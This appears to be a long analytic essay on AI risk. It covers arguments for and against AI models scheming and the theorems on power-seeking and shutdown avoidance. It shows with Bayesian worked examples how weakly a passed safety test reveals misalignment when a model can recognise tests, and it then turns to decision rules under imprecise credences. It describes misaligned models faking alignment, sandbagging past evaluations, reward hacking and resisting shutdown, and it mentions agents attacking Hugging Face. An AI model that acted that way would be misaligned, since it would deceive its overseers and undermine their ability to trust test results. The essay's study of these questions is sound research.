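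An experiment by Langosco and colleagues supports the more optimistic view. They trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training games corrected this, even though many other strange goals would still have fitted the training. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes replied that the agent was far too simple to scheme. A model that could scheme might perform well in training whatever its goal, so extra training games would not rule out bad goals.

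They also disagree about what a goal is. Belrose and Pope think counting goals makes sense only if an AI has a separate "goal slot" that training fills, and that real AIs are more like bundles of habits that we describe as goals afterwards. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Generating more plans would lead the system to produce odd ones that got good ratings, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating, but wouldn't make it blackmail anyone to avoid lawsuits. The example is a useful warning against treating every internal score as a desire. But people buy plane tickets because they want to be in New York, and developers are trying to build AIs that can plan in a similar way.

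The addition example refutes any argument that treats all behaviours consistent with the training data as equally likely. It is a much weaker objection to the hazy argument, which concludes only that we shouldn't dismiss scheming while we know little about what training favours. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the probability should be 25% or 2%. Rejecting the counting argument doesn't justify 0.1% either, because we still have to weigh the other reasons for and against expecting scheming.

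### Whether simpler goals are more likely

People who defend counting arguments can count programs instead of behaviours. Suppose a program is a string of ten bits, each set by a coin toss. A rule that takes three bits to state leaves seven free, so 128 strings follow it. A rule that takes six bits leaves four free, so 16 strings follow it. The shorter rule is therefore eight times as likely. For this reason Byrnes considers counting arguments and simplicity arguments equivalent.

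Counting programs avoids the false prediction about addition, because the rule for adding is short. Belrose and Pope object that a network that overfits could be even simpler, since it could do something trivial, such as answer zero, on every problem outside its training data. But its program would have to identify the 992 problems that need a proper answer, which takes many extra bits.

If training favours short programs, it might favour schemers, because a schemer can have any long-term goal, including the simplest, while a model that isn't scheming needs one of a few specific goals. But Carlsmith estimates that a schemer's program would be at most slightly shorter. A schemer must understand honesty to fake it, so both kinds of model need the same concepts and differ only in which one they aim at. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one. Even if a schemer's goal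 needed almost no bits, and each bit took one parameter, its program would be only about 50 parameters shorter, out of a trillion.

That saving is a negligible share of the model, but it could still matter a great deal. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, as in the coin-tossing example, saving 50 bits makes the program about 10¹⁵ times as likely. But a schemer has to work out when to pretend and when to stop, and if the instructions for this take more than 50 extra bits, schemers become the less likely kind. The result depends on how strongly training favours simplicity and how many extra instructions scheming needs, and researchers understand neither well. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning probably reduces a schemer's chances more than a simple goal raises them.

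The length of a program also depends on the programming language. We could choose a language that gives short descriptions to whatever is likely, but then "simple" would just mean "likely", and simplicity would be no evidence. A very strong preference for simplicity also leads to odd predictions. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up with that goal, which Carlsmith finds hard to believe.

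### Agents with randomly chosen goals

Counting arguments for scheming assume that many different goals would make power worth having. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that some means, such as staying alive or acquiring resources, help achieve almost any end, so agents with very different goals will pursue them. Several researchers have examined this mathematically by giving an imaginary agent random goals. They make different assumptions about how the goals are chosen and reach different results.

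In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study an agent that moves between a finite number of states, gets a reward in each, and always takes the best route. They start with any assignment of rewards to states and give equal weight to every way of shuffling those rewards. Suppose an agent can shut down for good, or enter a room and stay forever in whichever of two corners it prefers. If the rewards for these three outcomes are 0, 1 and 2, there are six ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two, so the agent avoids it in the other four. With nine corners, it would avoid shutdown in nine cases out of ten.

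Their theorems show more generally that if one choice leaves an agent with at least as many options as another, in a precise sense, then at least as many shuffles favour the first choice as favour the second. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, strengthen the result for one toy environment, where at least three quarters of the shuffles make it best to avoid shutdown. They suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions of this kind would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

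Thorstad objects that this depends on how we draw the states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that going there is best under most shuffles. With eight such states and two corners, Dreamland would contain the highest reward in eight cases out of ten. A sensible agent would probably regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. The number of states would then be a poor guide to what an agent will want, and the original conclusion relied on that number.

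Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about trained agents by shuffling rewards. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of shuffles that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be one.

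Even if power is useful for most goals, an agent may not pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe holds only if AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but their theorems do not prove it.

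Gallow makes a different assumption about goals. For every way the world could be, he draws an independent random number to represent how well it satisfies the AI's desires. He then asks whether a rational AI choosing among *n* options is more likely than 1 in *n* to pick a particular one. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the AI's present desires and allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. For example, an AI that wanted only to bring you milk as quickly as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources first.

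Gallow's assumption of independence is hard to accept for real motives. An AI that wanted paperclips would value a world with a million of them about as much as a world with a million and one. If an AI values similar worlds similarly, resources that help it bring about many of those worlds may be worth more to it than in his model.

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes less about the distribution of goals: no outcome is more likely than another to get a high value, no range of values is impossible, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. Tarsney defines having more power as being able to bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one choice allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If that choice also widens the range in every direction, the agent is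 almost certain to choose it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in many of these cases nobody can say which choice gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first choice lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally is certain to get a good result with the first choice, but has only a 5/6 chance with the second. An agent that wants just one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the first choice and a 1/2 chance with the second. Tarsney thinks his results predict more about AIs that have a good chance of nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal, and less about AIs that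 must compete with many others.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the prior question of what it is for a means to "promote" a goal. One agent's gain in power also need not reduce anyone else's. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends are ordering pizza, and each would go along with whatever any other suggested. Each then has complete power over the toppings, and no one has lost power.

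All these results describe what would follow if an AI's goals were random, but developers don't choose goals at random. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AIs' goals would resemble random draws. The theorems can help us work out what an AI with given motives might do, but they can't give us a prior over its motives.

### How trained systems behave

Since theory leaves the prior so uncertain, evidence from trained systems matters a good deal. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, for the right moral reasons, and he takes this as evidence that language models are less likely to pursue a badly stated goal regardless of the harm.

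But a right answer in conversation doesn't show how a model would act, and trained systems have sometimes pursued something other than what their developers wanted. In one of Thorstad's examples, developers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

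Thorstad replies that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the kind of failure that would lead an AI to disempower humanity. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied settings. The agents that attacked Hugging Face make it harder to dismiss misconduct as a problem of simple systems, though one attack can't show how common misconduct will be.

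A laboratory can record how often a model misbehaves across a set of test scenarios, but that rate is not the missing base rate. Testers choose scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, so the rate doesn't show how often it would do so in ordinary use. Observing misconduct also isn't enough to determine its cause, as the disagreement over the Hugging Face attack shows.

A large number of runs can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. We can learn a lot about how one model behaves in certain scenarios from a thousand runs, but they are still evidence about a single result of training. To find a base rate for motives, we would need to know the motives of many separately trained models, and later systems would have to resemble them. If one kind of misconduct became less common from one version of a model to the next, that would be good evidence that developers can reduce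 it, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable successor would want.

### What a passed test shows

Suppose a developer starts with a credence of 10% that a new model is misaligned, in the sense that it would do serious harm if it had the chance. Aligned models pass a certain safety test 99% of the time, and misaligned ones pass it 30% of the time. If the model passes, the credence that it is misaligned should fall to

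(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.03 / 0.921,

or about 3%. If misaligned models pass 90% of the time instead, the same calculation gives 0.09/0.981, or about 9%, so passing hardly changes anything. The table also shows what the developer should believe if the model fails.

| How often misaligned models pass | Credence in misalignment after a pass | Credence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
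| 30% | 3.3% | 89% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 53% |
| 99% | 10% | 10% |

Whether the credence in misalignment is 3.3% or 9.2% can change what the developer should do. Suppose a misaligned model would bring about future A, an aligned one would leave us in future B, and the disaster in A has a value of −2,000. With the other values in the payoff table unchanged, the developer should halt if the credence in misalignment is above 6.4%. So after a model passes, the developer should proceed if misaligned models pass 30% of the time, but halt if they pass 90% of the time.

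A misaligned model is more likely to pass if it can tell that someone is testing it. Suppose it always behaves well when it suspects a test, and behaves well 30% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in six cases out of seven, it will pass 90% of the time. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, it will pass about 97% of the time, and a pass will lower the developer's credence that it is misaligned only from 10% to 9.8%. This is one reason Carlsmith thinks schemers may be hard to detect, since they would pretend to be aligned in the tests meant to reveal their motives.

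A well-behaved model may also notice the signs of a test, so a model's suspicion isn't evidence that it is misaligned, but it does make its good behaviour less informative. Suppose a newer model misbehaves less often than an older one and also suspects tests more often. It may have better motives or be better at recognising tests, and we can't tell which from the lower rate of misconduct alone.

Repeating the test may not help. If each misaligned model had an independent 90% chance of passing each time, ten passes would lower the credence that the model is misaligned to about 4%. But if nine out of ten misaligned models recognise every test and always pass, while the rest always fail, the credence would still be almost 10% after ten passes. Testers learn more from a scenario that a model cannot distinguish from real use, or from evidence about its internal workings that doesn't depend on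 its behaviour.

Weak tests also do little to settle disagreements about the prior. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at 25%, while Belrose and Pope put it at 0.1%. Suppose these were their priors for misalignment, and that misaligned models pass a test 90% of the time and aligned models 99% of the time. A pass would lower the two estimates to about 23% and 0.09%. A failure would raise them to about 77% and 1%, which are still far apart.

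## When each side has reasons that cannot be weighed

Estimates of the probability of scheming as far apart as 25% and 0.1% both have serious reasons behind them, and a decision-maker can study all of those reasons and still not know how to weigh them. Greaves calls this predicament *complex cluelessness*. It arises when three things are true of a pair of actions:

- We have some reasons to think that the less foreseeable consequences of the first action would tend to be substantially better than those of the second.
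- We have some reasons to think the opposite.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is saving children's lives, which also increases the population. Charity evaluators estimate how many deaths from malaria bed nets prevent among children under five, and on that basis rank the nets among the best uses of a donation. They leave out the effects on population and politics. Critics worry that governments become less willing to provide health care when outsiders pay for it. These effects could be good or bad, and could be larger than the benefit to the children. Greaves observes that many people who want to do good with their money give little or nothing for this reason, although they don't think giving does harm.

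### Why inconclusive arguments don't make the odds even

The story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator cancels out the story in which walking past her does, because each step in one has a counterpart in the other. The arguments for and against pausing AI don't match up this way. Supporters say that a pause would let safety research catch up and give governments time to prepare. Opponents say that it might come while the most advanced models are still too different from the dangerous ones for researchers to learn much from them. They add that computing power and new methods could accumulate during the pause, so that progress jumps when it ends. They also argue that careful developers would be the most likely to comply, which would give reckless ones time to gain on them. As with the two stories about an American pause, different evidence bears on each of these points.

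A rule that assigned even odds whenever both sides had reasons and neither had won would give absurd results. Suppose the arguments are inconclusive about whether a pause would produce a treaty with China within two years, and equally inconclusive about whether it would produce one within five. If each claim gets a credence of one half, the treaty has no chance of coming in the third, fourth or fifth year, which nobody has given any reason to believe.

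### Credence as a range

When the evidence does not favour one of several credences over the others, a person could keep all of them. An *imprecise credence* is a belief state that we represent by a set of probability functions instead of one. Suppose the decision-maker choosing between proceeding and halting cannot rule out any credence *p* in future A from 0.3 to 0.7. With the values in the payoff table, halting's advantage over proceeding is 290*p* − 140.

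| Credence in future A | Proceed | Halt | Halting's advantage | Advantage if halting is worth 5 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | −41 | −53 | −48 |
| 0.4 | −4 | −28 | −24 | −19 |
| 0.5 | −20 | −15 | +5 | +10 |
| 0.6 | −36 | −2 | +34 | +39 |
| 0.7 | −52 | 11 | +63 | +68 |

The range represents a decision-maker who has no more reason to weight the credences in it evenly than to give extra weight to the low ones or the high ones. This differs from thinking that every credence is equally likely to be right, which would let the decision-maker average them and settle on 0.5.

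People with imprecise credences can still learn, by updating every credence in the set. Suppose again that a system passes a safety test half the time in future A and always in future B. One pass moves the range of probabilities for future A from 0.3–0.7 to about 0.18–0.54, which still includes the threshold of 0.48. A second, independent pass moves it to about 0.10–0.37, which is entirely below the threshold, so proceeding is better by 33 to 112.

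But a range can be too wide for a person to learn from evidence. A person whose highest credence in A was 0.999 would need 11 passes to bring it below the threshold, and one whose highest was 0.999999 would need 21. If the range includes every credence between 0 and 1, some credence in it will stay above the threshold however many passes there are. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects to such ranges partly because they can make learning from experience impossible. Anyone who uses a range therefore has to leave out some extreme credences, and needs a reason for doing so.

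### Incomparable is not the same as equally good

If the decision-maker had a precise credence of 14/29, or about 0.483, halting and proceeding would have the same expected value. Adding 5, or even 0.001, to the value of halting would then make it the better choice.

With credences from 0.3 to 0.7, adding 5 to the value of halting changes its advantage over proceeding from between −53 and +63 to between −48 and +68. The improved halt is better than the original at every credence, but some credences in the range still favour proceeding. Only an addition of more than 53 would make halting better than proceeding across the whole range. Philosophers call this *insensitivity to mild sweetening*, and it shows that two options can be incomparable without being equally good.

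The difference affects how a person should feel about choosing. In an old story, a donkey stands between two equally good piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Greaves points out that most of us would happily pick one. Many people are less relaxed about choosing under complex cluelessness, which suggests that having to choose arbitrarily isn't the only problem, perhaps because they don't believe the options are equally good.

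### The unawareness argument

A range of credences in A and B still leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. Anthony DiGiovanni has argued that these gaps are serious enough to undermine every attempt to do the most good for the world as a whole. He addresses impartial altruists, meaning people who want to benefit everyone, wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, develops a version of expected value that allows for outcomes we have conceived of only vaguely or not at all. In June 2026 he restated the whole argument in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, with three premises:

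- **Normative.** To justify preferring one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the action seems good.
- **Conceptual.** If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no grounds for expecting that the idealised value of one action would be higher than, lower than or equal to that of the other.
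- **Empirical.** Our understanding of the consequences of any two actions really is that coarse.

He concludes that we are never justified in preferring one action to another on these grounds. The conclusion does not cover other values, so we can still choose based on honesty and compassion even if we have no idea which action is better for the world overall.

DiGiovanni gives several reasons for the empirical premise. He thinks we cannot judge our effects on superintelligent AI, or on a civilisation spread through space, because we understand too little about how either would develop. What we know also puts few limits on what we might have missed, and the outcomes we have thought of fall into categories too broad to show whether an action's benefits outweigh its harms. He also cites past surprises, including an example from Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill of someone in the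 Middle Ages trying to improve the far future. That person might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably never have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution. A more recent case is the effort to warn people about the dangers of AI, which must have seemed plainly good at the time but may have encouraged people to found the companies that now compete to build the technology.

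DiGiovanni uses the debate over pausing AI as an example. After a lot of thought, a person cannot say whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of human extinction, but doesn't find the two sides equally strong either. This person gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who have signed an open letter calling for a pause, and then the number rises to 40,000. Suppose the new signatures are evidence favouring the pause by 1.1 to 1. Someone whose credence that a pause would help was exactly 0.5 should raise it to 0.52 and support the pause. Someone with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 should move to about 0.32 to 0.72, and would still have no view on whether a pause is more likely to raise or lower the risk.

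Michael Dickens cannot imagine being in this state of mind. He wrote one of the replies in *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an essay contest about DiGiovanni's argument, held on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible. If the two cases don't seem equally strong to him, then one of them seems stronger. He thinks he would learn something from the extra signatures, and he would attribute any wavering to not having finished thinking.

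### Whether unknown considerations cancel out

An obvious reply to the empirical premise is that if we don't know which way the unknown considerations point, we should expect the good and bad ones to cancel out. DiGiovanni attributes versions of this reply to MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares.

Suppose a decision-maker has a precise credence of 0.55 in future A, which gives halting an advantage of 19.5 in the payoff table. If the considerations missing from the table cancel out, halting is better. If they could add anything from −30 to +30 to that advantage, it lies between −10.5 and +49.5, and the decision-maker no longer knows which action is better.

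DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of the unknown considerations is no reason to think they balance exactly. We also learn something about the rest whenever we discover one. Suppose an analyst finds that a pause would push AI work into military laboratories. That counts against a pause, and there may be other harms like it that nobody has noticed. But the analyst may have found it only because people have searched harder for the harms of pausing than for the harms of carrying on, in which case more harms of carrying on remain to be found. Given such reasons on each side, we can't treat the remaining unknowns as equally likely to favor either one.

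One reader, Robi Rahman, replied that this would be good news, because if we know which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni said his claim was instead that the new information suggests corrections in several directions, and that it is unclear what they add up to.

Dickens defends cancelling with an example of two piles of objects that he can't see. Their owner is right-handed, so she may have put more in the right-hand pile. But she reads from left to right, so she may have favoured the left. He would be surprised if the piles weighed exactly the same, but he thinks it reasonable to expect no difference on average.

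That seems right for the piles, where both reasons are feeble and nothing else is known. It's less convincing for a pause, about which people have many specific reasons of different kinds. But DiGiovanni's point about symmetry shows only that something may be left over after cancelling, not that the remainder is large. If the missing considerations could shift the comparison by at most 10 either way, halting would still be better by between 9.5 and 29.5. The argument therefore depends heavily on how big the unknown effects could be, and past surprises are at best a rough guide to that.

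### Having to choose

Several critics reject the normative premise. Soares argues that we have to choose some action, however uncomfortable it is to pick a number, and that the choice amounts to a bet. DiGiovanni agrees that we must choose, but denies that choosing shows one action to be better for the world. A company director who can't tell whether halting would be better overall might still halt because she promised regulators that she would. She would then have a reason for her decision without having ranked the total consequences.

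Other critics propose relying on rules of thumb that don't require comparing expected values. DiGiovanni asks why we should think a given rule leads to better consequences. To answer, the critics would have to make a claim about the consequences, which brings back the original difficulty.

Chappell and Mogensen reply more bluntly that some actions are obviously better than others, so any argument to the contrary must have a false premise. The conclusion is hard to accept. When a reader asked DiGiovanni whether it covered a choice between torturing his own family and giving $100 to an animal charity, he said that it did. Other values forbid the torture, but he thinks we cannot say which action would be better for the world in total. In his view, we have to infer that an action has better total consequences from beliefs about what those consequences are, rather than perceive it directly, and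 an intuition about the result is no more reliable than those beliefs.

His reply explains why the intuition might be wrong, but many people will remain more confident that the torture is worse for the world than they are in any of his premises. They can reasonably conclude that one of the premises is false, but they would still need to find out which, because it affects what they should do next. If they decide that best guesses are legitimate, they should try to take even strange and remote considerations into account. Deciding instead that remote effects don't matter when we can't assess them would give them a reason to work on more immediate problems.

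### Losing by trading

Another criticism is that people who treat options as incomparable can be led into a sure loss. Suppose a government has halted AI work under an agreement with its rivals that makes the halt worth 5 more than a halt without one. If its credence in A ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, this halt is neither better nor worse than proceeding, so the government may drop the agreement and proceed. Later it may halt again without an agreement, because that is also incomparable with proceeding. This leaves it 5 worse off than when it began, whatever the right credence in A.

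Philosophers call a series of trades like this a *money pump*. DiGiovanni replies that the government can avoid the loss by refusing the second change. Its preferences didn't require either change, so refusing doesn't go against them. He cites Gustafsson for the argument that incomparability exposes people to money pumps. That argument assumes that what it is rational to do now depends only on the options still open, not on how we came to have them. DiGiovanni finds this assumption much less plausible than his own normative premise. His answer works well for one person with a good memory, but a government whose ministers change every few years would find it harder to apply.

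Elga (2010) uses a related argument about bets in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* to conclude that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. Suppose one bet pays 15 if future A doesn't happen and loses 10 if it does. A second bet pays 15 if A happens and loses 10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain 5. But for someone whose probability for A ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value of each bet runs from −2.5 to +7.5. If the bets are offered one after the other, that person may turn down both and miss the certain gain. The defence against the money pump applies here too. Someone who remembers refusing the first bet might accept the second, though that would no longer guarantee the 5. Foreseeing both offers and deciding about them together would be better.

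Another argument relies on the plausible rule that we should defer to what we would think if we knew more. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes will contain the policy of halting and which the policy of proceeding, then adds 5 to the value of the policy in the left one. Before opening them, you should prefer the left envelope, because its expected value is higher by exactly 5 at every credence. But you know that you will have no preference once you open them, because the left policy's advantage will be between −48 and +68 if it is halting and between −58 and +58 if it is proceeding. You therefore prefer the left envelope now while knowing that you won't when you are better informed, which breaks the rule.

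DiGiovanni, who cites Hare and Tarsney for arguments about deference, replies that rules like this don't show which action has the better expected consequences, so they can't justify preferring it. This answer is less secure than his reply about money pumps. As the contest entry *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out, his normative premise is about the verdict of a better-informed evaluator, and it allows us to reach that verdict indirectly. It would be odd to give that verdict so much importance in the premise and then treat other rules of deference as irrelevant. Still, the envelope case shows only that treating halting and proceeding as incomparable has an awkward consequence, not which of them to choose.

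### Best guesses and fragile credences

On the orthodox view of probability, a rational person settles on a credence by whatever means and then acts on it. Greaves thinks this view may be right, but she explores imprecise credences because complex cases seem to involve something deeper.

DiGiovanni reports that Greaves and MacAskill (2025) argue that unawareness does not change this picture fundamentally. In their view, we lack information about the consequences whether we are uncertain or unaware, and in both cases we can still weigh the possibilities against one another. DiGiovanni replies that someone who is merely uncertain can specify exactly which outcomes are being weighed. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, knows what getting wet is like. But "AI takes over" covers an enormous variety of futures, some far worse than others, and we would have to assign a single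 value to the whole set without knowing what it contains.

"AI takeover" covers a wide range of outcomes, which makes it hard to value, but this difficulty comes in degrees. "Rain" also covers everything from drizzle to a flood, and people can still give it an approximate value. To show that the value of an AI takeover can't be approximated well enough to guide a choice, DiGiovanni also needs the empirical premise.

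Gregory Lewis defends best guesses by citing forecasters' record. In December 2017 he estimated a 10% chance that another EU member would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. He had done almost no research, and the outcome depended on the complicated politics of 27 countries, but none of them scheduled one. Across many such questions, his quick guesses and those of the typical forecaster did clearly better than chance. Someone who kept every credence from 5% to 60% would have seen no reason to accept an even bet against a referendum, and would have missed an easy win. Lewis thinks that judging remote consequences is harder than this but not different in kind, so our best guesses about them should be somewhat better than nothing.

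DiGiovanni accepts the record as weak evidence in favour of our intuitions. But he argues that these intuitions may reflect things other than the truth, such as which possibilities people find interesting, and that we have no direct evidence of how well they work for remote consequences. He finds it unclear how to weigh these points, so the original problem recurs when we ask whether to trust our intuitions. Lewis's argument is stronger for AI questions that resemble ordinary forecasting questions, such as whether a rival would overtake a paused company within two years. It is weaker for whether a pause would make civilisation better over the next thousand years, which is unlike an ordinary forecasting question and which nobody will be able to check for a very long time.

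Lewis also has a different account of why cases like these are troubling. He thinks we can have a precise credence in a complex case, but that it is *fragile*, meaning that further thought or evidence could easily change it a lot. A credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads is resilient, since no amount of reflection would move it, but a credence of 0.5 in future A might become 0.3 or 0.7 after a month's work. On this view, the mistake is to act on the first number that comes to mind when we could improve it.

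The payoff table shows how much that month might be worth. At a credence of 0.5, the decision-maker should halt, for an expected value of −15. Suppose research is equally likely to move the credence to 0.3 or to 0.7. At 0.3 the decision-maker would proceed, for an expected value of 12, and at 0.7 would halt, for 11. The average is 11.5, so the research is worth up to 26.5.

Research may be less useful to someone with an imprecise credence. Narrowing the range from 0.3–0.7 to 0.4–0.6 would leave halting's advantage between −24 and +34, and the decision-maker would be no closer to a choice. DiGiovanni warns that people often study the tractable parts of a problem when the answer depends just as much on the intractable ones. Lewis can accept this warning, since a good investigation concentrates on whatever could change the decision. But when the time for research runs out, Lewis would act on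 the best guess, while DiGiovanni would turn to reasons other than the total consequences.

### Comparisons that survive imprecision

In the contest's winning entry, Elliott Thornley accepts much of DiGiovanni's case but argues that his conclusion still does not follow. Even people with imprecise credences can sometimes rule out an action, because a random choice between two other actions is better at every credence in their range.

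Suppose there is a third option, a half-hearted slowdown worth −20 in both futures. Neither original option is better than this at every credence *p* in A, since proceeding is worth −52 when *p* is 0.7 and halting is worth −41 when *p* is 0.3. But suppose the decision-maker uses a random device that gives a 45% chance of proceeding and a 55% chance of halting. This has an expected value of −17 − 0.5*p*, which is better than −20 whatever *p* is. So the decision-maker is justified in preferring the device to the slowdown without knowing anything about *p*.

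Thornley's argument is a good one against the claim that no preference is ever justified, if we can identify real actions like the slowdown. It helps less with the choice people care about. The decision-maker still has no reason to prefer halting to proceeding, and few people would want a random device to determine a country's AI policy. One judge objected that an action can pass Thornley's test by being best at a single credence while being terrible at others, which is weak support for choosing a career or passing a law.

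Magnus Vinding, who shared second place and wrote under the name "unsharp", objects that imprecise credences can remove a preference too abruptly. If the range in our example ran from 0.48 to 0.9, halting's advantage would run from −0.8 to +121. A single credence at the bottom of the range would make the two options incomparable, even though almost every other credence strongly favours halting.

Vinding proposes that preferences should come in degrees. One of his measures divides the distance between the midpoints of two actions' ranges of expected values by half the ranges' combined width. For the range from 0.48 to 0.9, this gives about 0.99 in favour of halting. For the range from 0.3 to 0.7, it gives about 0.09. The measure distinguishes two cases that would otherwise both be called "incomparable". But it depends on exactly where the ranges end, and people who adopt ranges usually can't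 say whether they should stop at 0.7 or 0.75.

The judges, DiGiovanni among them, saw promise in the winning essays but said that none had changed their minds significantly. They reserved a larger prize of up to $50,000 for an essay that did.

### Everyday choices and where the line falls

If the unawareness argument ruled out every decision whose consequences we don't fully understand, it would rule out nearly every decision. Richard Ngo makes this objection in general terms, and Dickens applies it to eating a sandwich. We can't list everything that might follow from eating one, and something we haven't conceived of could always make it a disaster.

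DiGiovanni replies that actions become incomparable only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. We understand quite well what sandwiches do to people, and people have safely eaten a great many. Any reasonable way of filling in the details therefore gives the same answer, at least for the local consequences an ordinary eater cares about. Dickens answers that by definition we don't know what is missing from our picture, so we can't show that less is missing in the sandwich case. Both judgements apply past experience to a new case, and he sees only a difference of degree between them.

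Dickens is right that the difference between eating a sandwich and pausing AI is a matter of degree, but a difference of degree is enough for DiGiovanni's argument. A long record of people eating sandwiches safely limits how much harm sandwiches could be doing through unknown mechanisms, because the harm would have shown up whatever caused it. We have no comparable record of pausing AI, so we can't limit its unknown harms in the same way.

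Greaves notes that her three conditions also apply to hard but familiar decisions, such as whether to have children, which job to take or whether a country should go to war. Someone paralysed by every such choice would seem to have something wrong with them. She suggests that either it may be just as mistaken to make so much of arbitrariness when giving to charity, or the three conditions don't explain why decisions about giving feel so uncomfortable.

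Jim Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, tries to find the line between comparable and incomparable. He imagines a train whose stops are decisions that get steadily less clear. At the first stop, you can refrain from pressing a button that is certain to cause human extinction, as almost everyone who thinks extinction is bad would. At the next, you can stop a superintelligent AI that hates humanity from trying to wipe it out. This decision is slightly less clear because, if humanity survived the attempt, it might be better prepared for the next one.

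The threats are weaker at later stops, and this complication grows. By the time the train reaches ordinary activities, such as persuading the American government to take nuclear risks more seriously, there are several more complications. Officials might neglect AI as a result, or rivals might see the new policy as a threat. One passenger always gets off before the first realistic decision, but she admits she doesn't know exactly where she should.

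A heap of sand differs from a few grains even though no sharp line separates them, so the lack of a sharp line does not refute DiGiovanni. But his empirical premise is that we cannot compare any two real actions, and a single clear exception would refute it. He allows that people with much more evidence and better theories might be able to compare some actions.

Facts about AI can determine which side of the line a particular decision falls on. If evidence about rivals, computing power and the behaviour of trained systems narrowed the credence in future A to between 0.5 and 0.7, halting would be better by 5 to 63. Someone with imprecise credences and someone who relied on a best guess would then both halt, unless they thought that considerations missing from the table could outweigh the difference. How large those considerations could be also depends partly on facts, and the answer is different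 for a minister who cares about the next ten years than for an altruist who counts every future generation.

Other parts of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose two people have read the same evidence and both think it fits any credence from 0.3 to 0.7. One takes 0.5 as a best guess and halts, because halting is then better by 5. The other has no preference, because they see no justification for choosing 0.5 over 0.45, and at 0.45 proceeding would be better by 9.5. No experiment on an AI system could settle this, because they disagree about when a person is entitled to act on a number.

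## Decision rules for disputed or unknown probabilities

People still have to make decisions when they don't feel entitled to rely on a single probability. Engineers and operations researchers have the same problem, and use the term *deep uncertainty* for decisions where the evidence is extremely poor (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022). Several decision rules don't require precise probabilities, and we can compare them by applying them to the payoff table.

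### A third option

Suppose the decision-maker can also proceed under tests and stop if the system fails them. This option, "testing", is worth 0 in future A and +10 in future B.

| | Future A | Future B | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −100 | +60 | −100 | 150 |
| Halt | +50 | −80 | −80 | 140 |
| Test | 0 | +10 | 0 | 50 |

With a single credence *p* in future A, testing has an expected value of 10 − 10*p*. Proceeding is best if *p* is below 1/3, halting is best if *p* is above 9/14 (about 0.64), and testing is best in between. Two people with credences of 0.45 and 0.5 would disagree if they could only proceed or halt, but both would choose to test if they could. People with credences of 0.3 and 0.7 would still disagree.

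### Choosing the best worst case

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It picks testing, because testing's worst outcome, 0, is better than −80 or −100.

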